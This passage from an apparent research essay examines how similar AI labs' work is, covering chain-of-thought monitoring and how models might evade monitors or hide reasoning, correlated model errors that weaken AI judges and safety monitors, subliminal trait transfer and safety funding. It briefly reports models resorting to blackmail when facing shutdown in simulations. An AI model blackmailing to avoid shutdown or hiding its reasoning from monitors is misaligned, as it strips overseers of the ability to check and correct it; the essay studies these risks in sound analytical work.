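Outside researchers don't seem to make up for the concentration in the labs' technical work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers published at AI and ethics venues from 2020 to 2025. About 72% of them fall into three areas: interpretability (34.9%), deliberate attacks on models (19.3%) and alignment training (18.2%). Almost 94% of the papers rely on automated measurements. The paper's claim that catastrophic risks are almost absent from this research is harder to assess, because someone studying a model's internal workings may hope to prevent a catastrophe without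 mentioning one.

### Reading models' written reasoning

Labs with different safety agendas can still depend on the same property of their models. The clearest current example is that reasoning models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, as a chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it and flag signs of bad intentions before the reasoning model acts.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a later layer can pass a result back to an earlier one only by outputting it as a token. A long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text. Models learn to write from human language, so people can usually understand the text. Misbehaving models have written phrases such as "Let's hack"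 and "Let's sabotage".

On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Monitoring this reasoning is less reliable, because a model could stop writing it down and still do the task. Even on a hard task, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

Of the paper's 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They recommend monitoring as an addition to other safeguards and warn that it could stop working in several ways:

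- **More reinforcement learning.** If training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning may drift away from readable English.
- **Training on the reasoning itself.** A model rewarded for short or harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write text that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.
- **Indirect pressure.** Training a model to give answers that look good can also change its reasoning, because the same network produces both.
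- **New architectures.** A model that can take more steps internally needs to write down fewer of them.

All the frontier labs use reasoning RL, so if more of it makes reasoning unreadable at one lab, it may do the same at the others. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a cheap way to watch for this. An AI model scores whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer.

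In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. The company found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit Korbak and colleagues' explanation. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. A model can thus behave better on average while becoming harder to check,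 which is worse overall if the rare failures are the dangerous ones.

Whether other labs should expect a similar decline depends on why monitorability fell. If the cause was more reinforcement learning, rivals that train the same way should expect one. If it was the looped design that OpenAI has reportedly used but not confirmed, only labs that adopt the design are at risk. Kahn reports that several safety experts worried more about other companies copying the design and taking it further than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

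A standard would help because a lab that gives up an efficient design bears the whole disadvantage itself, while every lab benefits if readable reasoning remains normal. If looping saves a tenth of the computing power needed for training, for example, a lab that refuses to use it falls behind. The same kind of externality makes labs' research too similar in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, but here it can lead a lab to abandon readable reasoning when a planner would want every lab to keep it.

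Monitoring is also an argument against variety in model design. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that for developers to rely on monitoring, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs" with readable reasoning. Otherwise, developers would need another model to translate the reasoning into text. A lab that replaced the transformer might make capabilities research less correlated but lose this safeguard. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider monitorability before they adopt a new architecture, but warn that protecting it unconditionally could rule out better ways of making models safe.

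Labs could better address this shared dependence by each adding safeguards that don't rely on readable reasoning. A second monitor that read the same text would add little, because both monitors could fail for the same reason. Interpretability could provide a second safeguard, but Korbak and colleagues say it still needs breakthroughs before it is reliable enough for this. That makes the concentration of research on interpretability easier to defend, provided that researchers try several methods.

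### Whether the field works on easy problems

In a December 2024 postmortem of the field, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers work where results come easily and avoid the problems that will matter most for much more capable AI. He compared them to the man in the old joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. People who make visible progress attract money and recruits, he said, so the field fills up with similar work even if everyone in it is sincere.

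The paper counts fit this account but can't confirm it. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write papers about. A researcher who spends three years on a hard problem without a result barely shows up in such a count, so the published work would look easy even if many people were trying harder problems.

The main reply is that research on current models is the most informative kind available. If language models develop into human-level AI fairly smoothly, what researchers learn now will carry over. Experiments can also reveal problems that nobody predicted, as happened with emergent misalignment, or show that a favoured tool doesn't work. Theoretical research has a weaker recent record. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading proponent of research on the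 mathematical foundations of agency, moved away from it because it doubted the work would produce significant results in time.

The disagreement depends on whether solving today's problems makes the harder ones easier. Suppose ten researchers have two rounds to solve an easy problem and a hard one, and AI is safe only if they solve both. In each round, each researcher works on one problem, with an independent 50% chance of solving it if it's the easy one and 5% if it's the hard one.

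| Plan | Chance of solving both if the easy solution doesn't help | Chance if it doubles the odds on the hard problem in round two |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on the easy problem, then all on the hard one | 40% | 65% |
| Four on the easy problem and six on the hard one, then all on the hard one | 52% | 70% |
| All ten on the easy problem in both rounds | 0% | 0% |

The first plan does much better if the easy solution helps, but the mixed plan is still ahead, because four researchers already have a 94% chance of solving the easy problem and adding the other six raises that chance only a little. The reply to Wentworth is therefore a good reason for many people, but not nearly everyone, to work on current models. His criticism is strongest if researchers never move on, as in the last row.

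The numbers are invented, and the result would change if nobody could make progress on the hard problem until the easy one was solved, because everyone should then start with the easy one. To test the claim, researchers could write down before an experiment what it should reveal about more capable models, then check those predictions on later models. If most of the predictions failed, work on current models would be less informative than its defenders believe.

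### Whether AI researchers would add variety

AI systems are starting to do some safety research. In an early example that Delaney and colleagues describe, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2 do. Google DeepMind has a team working on automated alignment research, according to Arb Research.

Automation could widen the range of safety research by letting labs test unpromising ideas with little effort. Arora and colleagues argue that firms have more reason to vary their projects when they run many of them, so a lab with thousands of automated researchers could assign some of them to neglected problems.

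Using AI agents for safety research could also narrow the range of research, because the agents make the fastest progress when a computer can grade the result. Most safety research already relies on automated measurements, so the agents would be most useful in areas that are already crowded. They would be less useful for questions such as what it means for a model to have a goal, where people disagree about what would count as an answer. If every lab used copies of a few similar models, the agents might also propose similar ideas and make the same mistakes.

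Suppose 80 of 100 researchers work on problems that a computer can grade and 20 on problems that it can't. If AI makes the first group ten times as productive and doesn't help the second, the share of output devoted to hard-to-grade problems falls from 20% to about 2%. If 40 people then move from the first group to the second, the share rises to only 13%, but the amount of work on those problems is triple what it was at the start. The field would look narrower by paper counts, even though the neglected problems were getting more attention.

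Labs could make automation's effect on the variety of safety research easier to judge by publishing how their human safety researchers divide their time before and after the labs automate part of the work. Automation is probably adding variety if the researchers move to problems that AI can't yet handle, and probably reducing it if they mostly supervise more experiments of the old kind.

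## Whether similar AI systems are easier or harder to make safe

If labs build similar systems, a safety technique that works at one lab will probably work at the others. But an unnoticed flaw in one system may also be present in the rest. Whether variety would make AI safer depends partly on whether one bad system is enough to cause a disaster.

### How similarity helps safety research

Suppose developing a safeguard for one design takes 10 units of work, and adapting it to another system of the same design takes 1. Protecting five systems then takes 14 units if they share a design and 50 if each has its own.

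Training on human feedback has spread to all the major labs. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) points out that no law requires it, but a lab that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage. Gleave, who works at the non-profit FAR AI, wants researchers to develop other safety techniques that labs would adopt for the same reason.

Similarity also makes it easier to use common tests and rules. Gleave cites an experiment in which a wide variety of models resorted to blackmail in simulations where they faced being shut down. A regulator could require every lab to run a test like that.

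Outside researchers can't look inside closed models, so they study open-weight models as stand-ins. The more alike the open and closed models are, the more likely the findings are to apply to both. Gleave considers capable open models a big benefit for independent researchers, but AI companies' growing secrecy makes it harder to know how closely the open models resemble the closed ones.

AI systems with similar designs can have different safeguards. Some labs add protections against misuse and others don't, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its protections.

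### The claim that we are lucky the labs are alike

In April 2025, a commenter on an AI safety forum argued that we are lucky the labs build AI in much the same way. By this reasoning, if four labs take the same approach, humanity goes extinct only if that approach is dangerous enough, but if they take four different approaches, any one of them could be enough. The commenter was therefore more worried about Google DeepMind than about OpenAI or Anthropic, because its research seemed less correlated with the other labs'.

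Suppose five systems each have a 10% chance of a catastrophic flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one system is flawed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the flaws are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, but then all five systems fail together.

| Number of flawed systems | Independent flaws | Perfectly correlated flaws |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 10% |
| At least two | 8% | 10% |
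| At least three | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

The average number of flawed systems is 0.5 in both cases. If there were a 50% chance that flaws in the five systems were perfectly correlated and a 50% chance that they were independent, at least one system would be flawed 25% of the time and all five would be flawed 5% of the time.

Independent flaws are worse than shared ones when one bad system can do irreversible harm by itself. Misuse is the clearest example, because a terrorist can look for whichever model will help. Gleave says that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model".

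Correlated flaws are worse when people rely on safe systems to detect, contain or replace a flawed one. Suppose a flawed system causes a catastrophe unless the safe ones stop it. Independent designs are safer only if the safe systems succeed more than about 76% of the time, and we don't know whether they would.

Even a fairly safe new design can add risk. Suppose five labs share a design that has a 10% chance of a flaw. If one lab switches to an unrelated design with only a 2% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one system is flawed rises from 10% to 11.8%, while the chance that all five are flawed falls from 10% to 0.2%. If all five labs switched to the new design, both chances would be 2%. A safer design therefore helps most if it replaces the old one or can protect people from it.

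*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if AI systems are alike, aligning the first advanced one is critical because later ones will probably turn out the same way. In the example, if the first system is sound, the other four are also sound when flaws are perfectly correlated, but there is a 34% chance that at least one of them is flawed when flaws are independent. Similarity is therefore an advantage if tests can find a flaw early. If the flaw appears only after years of use, every lab may already have built it into its products.

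### Whether models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

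| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Most of this agreement isn't due to companies reusing their own work. Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. According to the regression for Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong.

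Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to choose them too. The measure is also limited to how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. Even so, the finding matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because two models that give the same wrong answer seem to confirm each other.

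Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But the models also tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction, so an applicant underrated by one model was more likely to be underrated by others.

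### Similar models as judges

Labs increasingly use AI models to check other models' work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether the checks are less reliable when the two models are similar. Their measure of similarity has the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5, which is their agreement above chance (0.09) divided by the maximum possible (0.18). Goel and colleagues' version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and factors in the probability each model assigned to each answer.

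In one study, nine models graded other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84, partly because the similar models were often more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge.

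In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, but on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

This bias could be dangerous in a safety monitor. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous errors on average but 50% of those made by models similar to itself. If a similar model makes 100 such errors, the monitor misses 50, rather than the 10 its average would predict. A lab that chooses a monitor from another company should still measure how much the two models' errors overlap, because models from different companies can miss the same errors.

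Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, might not be enough to make models' errors more varied. If so, part of the similarity may come from training data or from what the tests measure, and a lab could change its architecture and still share other labs' blind spots.

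Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover the latest models. They also rely mainly on factual and reasoning questions, and two models that make the same mistake in chemistry won't necessarily share a hidden goal or be vulnerable to the same attack.

### Whether models give the same answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how similar AI models' responses are when a request has many good answers. It collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 such requests and used software to score how close the responses were in meaning. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.81.

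In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some words. They reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and found that answers expressing different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average similarity Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore about what we would expect if the models' answers expressed different ideas.

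A smaller effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. But that test measured repetition within single models, so the difference is weak evidence that separate labs' models produce similar ideas.

Neither study compared models with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, but people have long made the same comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a separate study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that did include people, and it found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

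Some of the similarity may also be easy to reduce. The most effective rewordings of the request lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. This similarity is a smaller worry for safety than shared errors, but it matters if someone consults several models to get independent ideas about a risk.

### Traits that pass between models

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

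Cloud's team found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation was that when two models start with the same weights, training one on the other's output makes it more like the other, even in ways unrelated to the data.

Later studies disagree about whether a shared base is strictly necessary, but the effect is much stronger with one:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.
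- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in only a few percent.
- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any untreated one, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by 0.8 points.

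The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and usually also when they tested with different instructions from those used in training. However, Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA in a small model.

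One lab is unlikely to influence another through number sequences. Ordinary text is a more realistic route, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which filtered text passed preferences between different families of models.

The danger is clearest within a lab or among companies that build on the same open-weight model. If a lab uses one model to write training data for another with the same base, the data could pass on a fault that the lab's filters don't catch. A frontier lab that trains on a rival's output is probably at less risk, because its base model usually differs from the rival's.

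### Similarity within a lab and across labs

One lab's models would be similar to each other even if every lab used a different method, so only similarity across labs bears directly on whether sharing a method makes the labs' models fail together.

| Evidence | Within one lab or model | Across labs |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | 2 to 7 points more agreement for models from the same company | Well above chance for models from different companies |
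| Similar errors and judges (Goel and colleagues) | Some judges and models come from the same family | Errors more alike among more capable models from different developers |
| Similar answers (Jiang and colleagues) | Average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases | 0.71 to 0.82 between models, but some pairs share a developer |
| Subliminal learning | Strong when models share a base | Weak or absent for number sequences |

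The best evidence of similarity across labs is therefore about errors. It is good reason for a customer or a safety team not to treat two labs' models as independent checks, but it doesn't show how correlated catastrophic flaws would be, and the five-system example depends on that correlation.

### Safer designs and lost safeguards

A new design might avoid a danger that current systems share, as researchers working on safety by design hope. It might also make existing safety work useless. For example, monitors that depend on readable reasoning would not work if the new system's reasoning were unreadable.

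Suppose a language model has a 20% chance of a catastrophic flaw without safeguards, and existing safeguards cut this to 10%. An alternative with a 12% chance without safeguards is safer by design, but if none of the existing safeguards work on it, it is more dangerous than the original model with them. If they halve its risk too, it falls to 6%. Before encouraging labs to switch, a planner would therefore want to know how many safeguards would still work. The planner might also fund new ones while the alternative is still small and cheap to study.

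Researchers could test whether similar AI systems are easier or harder to make safe by applying safeguards developed for transformers to hybrids, text diffusion models and world models of similar ability. They should also test whether these alternatives fail on the same cases as transformers. The argument for variety would be strongest if most of the safeguards still worked and the failures were different. If the safeguards stopped working but the failures were the same, the new designs would need new safeguards without offering the main safety benefit of variety, which is that different systems fail on different cases.

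## Whether public and philanthropic money can restore variety

Governments and charities can fund any worthwhile research that labs leave undone. Their budgets are small compared with the labs', so they should look for projects that are valuable to society but that no lab will take up alone. It is difficult to find and fund these projects without also paying for work that labs would do anyway.

### Targeted and general subsidies

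In the original two-approach example, both labs choose A because moving to B would lower a lab's expected payoff by 2.5. If each project costs 10, a government that paid half the cost of both would spend 10 without changing either lab's choice, because A would still be better by 2.5. A grant of slightly more than 2.5 for work on B would lead one lab to move and raise the chance of a solution from 50% to 65%.

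This reasoning fits Letina's conclusion that subsidies should go to projects with high development costs and high potential payoffs. In the earlier example with ten approaches, both firms pursue the three cheapest and leave the three most expensive untried. The next table compares a 20% subsidy for all research with grants just large enough to make approaches 8 and 9 worthwhile for one firm.

| Policy | Both firms pursue | One firm pursues | Nobody pursues | Chance of innovation | Public cost |
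|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 1 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 10 | 70% | 0 |
| 20% of all research costs | 1 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 10 | 90% | 11 |
| Grants for 8 and 9 only | 1 to 3 | 4 to 9 | 10 | 90% | Just over 2 |

The general subsidy costs more than five times as much for the same chance of innovation, because most of it goes to projects the firms would have pursued anyway. It also leads a second firm to pursue approach 4. If approaches 8 to 10 each cost 15, this duplication would be its only effect on what the firms pursue.

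Cheap loans have a similar drawback. In the model by Brunner and colleagues, a lower interest rate increases both variety and duplication. With the numbers above, cutting the rate from 20% to zero would add one new approach and one duplicate. A small cash grant without conditions would add neither, because a firm that still had to borrow for its last project would borrow a little less.

A subsidy for all research can hurt the research that most needs support. *Basically Trapped* (2025) models an economy in which firms doing basic and applied research compete for skilled workers. In the model, a uniform subsidy mainly helps the strongest applied firms, whose hiring raises wages and makes basic research less profitable. Overall welfare rises by only 0.61%. AI labs also compete for researchers, so a tax credit for all AI research could make it more expensive for a small lab to hire researchers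 to pursue a different approach.

*Welfare Effects of R&D Support Policies* (Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen, 2024) uses data on Finnish research projects to estimate that subsidies and tax credits raise R&D by 30% to 50% compared with no support. How much firms invested mattered more than how many firms did any R&D. After accounting for the cost of applying for subsidies, the paper finds that tax credits raise welfare by about 1%. General support therefore gets firms to spend more on R&D, but the extra spending does not necessarily make research more varied.

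The weakness of targeting is that the funder needs to know a lot. If the government in the example didn't know how small a grant would suffice and paid the whole cost of approaches 8 and 9, it would spend 17, more than the general subsidy costs. *Subsidizing Research Programs With Severe Information Constraints* (2017) shows that poorly informed officials can still do well with matching subsidies, which pay a fixed share of whatever a firm spends. For competing firms, a matching subsidy combined with an unrestricted grant gives the best possible result if raising public money has no extra cost to the economy. That is a good argument for simple subsidies when the aim is more research, but a funder who wants different research still has to choose the alternatives, or at least rule out the usual method.

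A model by the economist Gretz supports public funding for risky, high-reward projects that firms wouldn't undertake, but a programme limited to these may miss low-risk projects with greater expected benefits. In AI, one such low-risk project might be writing fast, reliable software for architectures other than the transformer. This unglamorous work would probably succeed, and every later test of those architectures would benefit from it.

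Some research is worth funding mainly because it makes later research easier. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) place questions on a line and assume that neighbouring questions have similar answers. If researchers know only the answer to question 0, the variance of their estimate for question 4 is 4. Discovering the answer to question 8 reduces that variance to 2 and makes the questions in between easier to study. Carnehl and Schneider call such distant discoveries moonshots. Moonshots have little immediate value, and researchers left to themselves choose questions too close to what is already known. Moonshots are worth funding if society is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

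### Whether grants change what scientists do

The best-known evidence on grant design comes from American biomedical research. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied mostly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funded people rather than projects, for five years at a time. Its first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment got two years of reduced funding to wind down their work. NIH grants were usually shorter, covered a specific project and were harder to renew after a failure.

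Azoulay and his colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved into newer topics and published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. We would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks. The comparison adjusted for the scientists' earlier careers, but it can't isolate the effect of longer, more forgiving grants, because HHMI also picked scientists for their promise and gave them money and prestige.

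Such grants leave the choice of direction to the scientist. In 2020 the economist Kyle Myers studied what it costs a funder to make that choice. The NIH sets aside some money for calls for applications on particular topics, and Myers compared the text of these calls with scientists' earlier publications to see who applied and for how much. He found that persuading a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of money. The calls also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

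For AI, Myers's finding suggests funding people who already work on alternatives to transformers, or students who haven't specialised yet, before trying to persuade transformer experts to switch. Switching may be cheaper in AI than in biomedicine, because AI researchers don't have a laboratory built around one topic. Governments can also set a direction for laboratories they own. The European Commission (2024) considers such laboratories important for targeted innovations, and universities important for adapting to society's needs.

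### Public money for new AI methods

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, follows the theory of targeted subsidies quite closely. In May 2026 it opened a €125 million competition that excludes incremental improvements to existing architectures (SPRIND, *The Vision*, 2026). The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe’s first frontier AI* explains that European teams that copied today's frontier labs would lose on cost and speed, and no European public funder could afford to change that. A new type of AI might give them a better chance.

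Applicants had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to keep learning. In July a jury of ten, including academics, founders and people from large technology companies, chose ten teams from five countries. According to SPRIND's press release (2026), each team can get up to €3 million in the first stage, which runs until February 2027. Up to six will then get another €8 million each, and up to three of those a further €15.5 million. SPRIND takes no shares in return.

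SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Stage 1 of Next Frontier AI* (2026) lists projects on world models for robots, continual learning, streams of sensor data and automated science. One approach is to train a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of text or images. Investors already fund other labs working on world models and continual learning, so SPRIND's money probably adds more variety when it goes to methods without rich private backers.

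Starting ten projects and dropping most of them is close to what Nelson recommended for aircraft prototypes. But the first cut comes after only about seven months, and a team that starts slowly could lose the chance of another €23.5 million. This schedule is much less forgiving than an HHMI appointment and may favour methods that produce an impressive demonstration early.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports a wider range of smaller projects. ARIA's *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026) offers up to £500,000 each for work in several areas, including one called Nature Computes Better. ARIA also has a £42 million programme, Scaling Compute, to find hardware that would make AI computation a thousand times cheaper. If Hooker is right that hardware helps determine which methods succeed, the programme could help alternative methods that run badly on today's chips.

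### Public and philanthropic money for safety

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of other funders. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try to. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding is £27 million. AISI judged the first proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely usefulness and the team's ability, and sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board.

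Some of the projects come from fields that AI labs rarely draw on. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what changes if developers make a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. If Myers's finding applies here, it makes sense to let economists and physicists use tools they already know instead of paying them to become machine-learning engineers.

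Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for its Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception or hidden goals. LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It works on safety by design, which companies have mostly left to others.

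AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so most of the projects are still young. It had planned another round for the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026 and said other academic grants would follow. A single round may not be enough to build up a neglected field, because researchers who enter it for one grant may have to leave when it ends.

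ARIA has two larger programmes. *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million effort to build open-source tools that let AI agents write software and prove mathematically that it meets its specification. In one early project, a team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. *ARIA Scaling Trust* describes the second programme, which has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and check each other's actions safely. This work is close to multi-agent safety, an area that labs have neglected.

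Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder. It funded about $12 million of technical research on alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Early in 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Schmidt Sciences, another foundation, awarded $10 million to 27 AI safety projects around the same time.

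### How far the money goes

SPRIND's €125 million over two years is about 0.6% of the $23 billion that The Economist counted for new research labs. A SPRIND team that reached the last stage would have about 3% as much money as AMI Labs has raised.

Safety budgets are harder to compare because the labs don't publish theirs. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for R&D and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. The Alignment Project's £27 million, roughly $36 million, would cover little more than a day of that spending. This comparison understates the grants' relative size, since they also pay for people and most of Anthropic's compute probably isn't for safety research. But if even 1% of that compute spending went to safety, it would be $59 million in six months.

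Grant size also limits which experiments academics can run. The largest Alignment Project grant, £1 million, could pay for DeepSeek's $294,000 training of R1 four times if none of it were spent on salaries, but not for the $5.6 million final run that produced R1's base model. Academics can therefore test new ways of training an open-weight model, but can rarely test a new architecture at a scale that would convince a frontier lab.

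Shared public computers could fill part of this gap. The UK's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of DeepSeek's base model would cover about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about three weeks on the whole machine. A government could reserve a machine like this a few times a year for large tests of the alternatives that had improved fastest with size in small tests. Other researchers would have to wait, so the large tests would need to be worth more than the many small projects they displaced.

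The Alignment Project offers money, cloud computing and API credits. API credits pay for using a company's existing models, so they are useful for studying the shared recipe but not for replacing it. Cloud computing is more flexible, because a researcher can use it to train a different kind of model.

### Paying for what labs would do anyway

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the clearest example of a funder finding that labs might do the work it planned to fund. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop machine-learning abilities for AI with verifiable safety guarantees, but it cancelled the award in November 2025. Programme director David Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would probably "come online soon by default". A dedicated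 team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA wouldn't select one. ARIA later also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

Stopping was a sensible way to avoid duplication, but ARIA also gave up on funding an independent group to do its own machine learning, and its tools now depend on models that mostly come from the labs. Dalrymple hopes the labs will use the tools to train better models. The programme still adds variety to safety research, because a small, trusted program can check any model's proof. A flaw that frontier models share would then be less likely to get past the check, provided people had specified the right property to prove.

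AISI's *Grants* describes another way to avoid paying for work that would happen anyway. AISI's Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project, asks for research that wouldn't take place without the money. Applicants have an incentive to claim this, and AISI can't easily check. A better test would be to follow the 41 Alignment Project proposals that were shortlisted but didn't get a grant. If most of those researchers carried out their projects with other money, or a lab soon published the same results, the grants probably changed little.

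The Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears for work that meets agreed milestones. ARIA now funds cybersecurity teams in eight-week sprints, with a separate team trying to break each system they build. Short cycles suit software that testers can attack, and they limit the public money spent on failing projects. They are a poor fit for research that may produce nothing to report for two years, which is the kind labs are most likely to neglect.

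### When funders think alike

A few organisations pay for much of this research, and they often support the same projects. ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all back the Alignment Project. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences were among LawZero's first donors, and AISI's coalition later supported it too. Joint funding makes larger projects possible, but a funder that treats another's grant as evidence of quality can start an information cascade. Labs that help pay for safety research could also steer it towards their own models, although the grants for economics and Scientist AI suggest that the Alignment Project has stayed fairly broad.

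Reviewers may also dislike unfamiliar ideas. In a 2016 study, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers score 150 medical research proposals and found that the most novel ones got lower scores. How much this matters depends on how a funder combines reviewers' opinions. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of supporting an unusual proposal. A panel of five that decides by majority will fund it 6% of the time. If five separate funders each rely on one reviewer, at least one will fund it 67% of the time. If the reviewers always agree, the chance is 20% under either system.

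Having several independent funders would help unusual ideas, but would also let through more bad ones. This tradeoff is reasonable for small first grants. For larger awards, funders could wait for results or require wider agreement.

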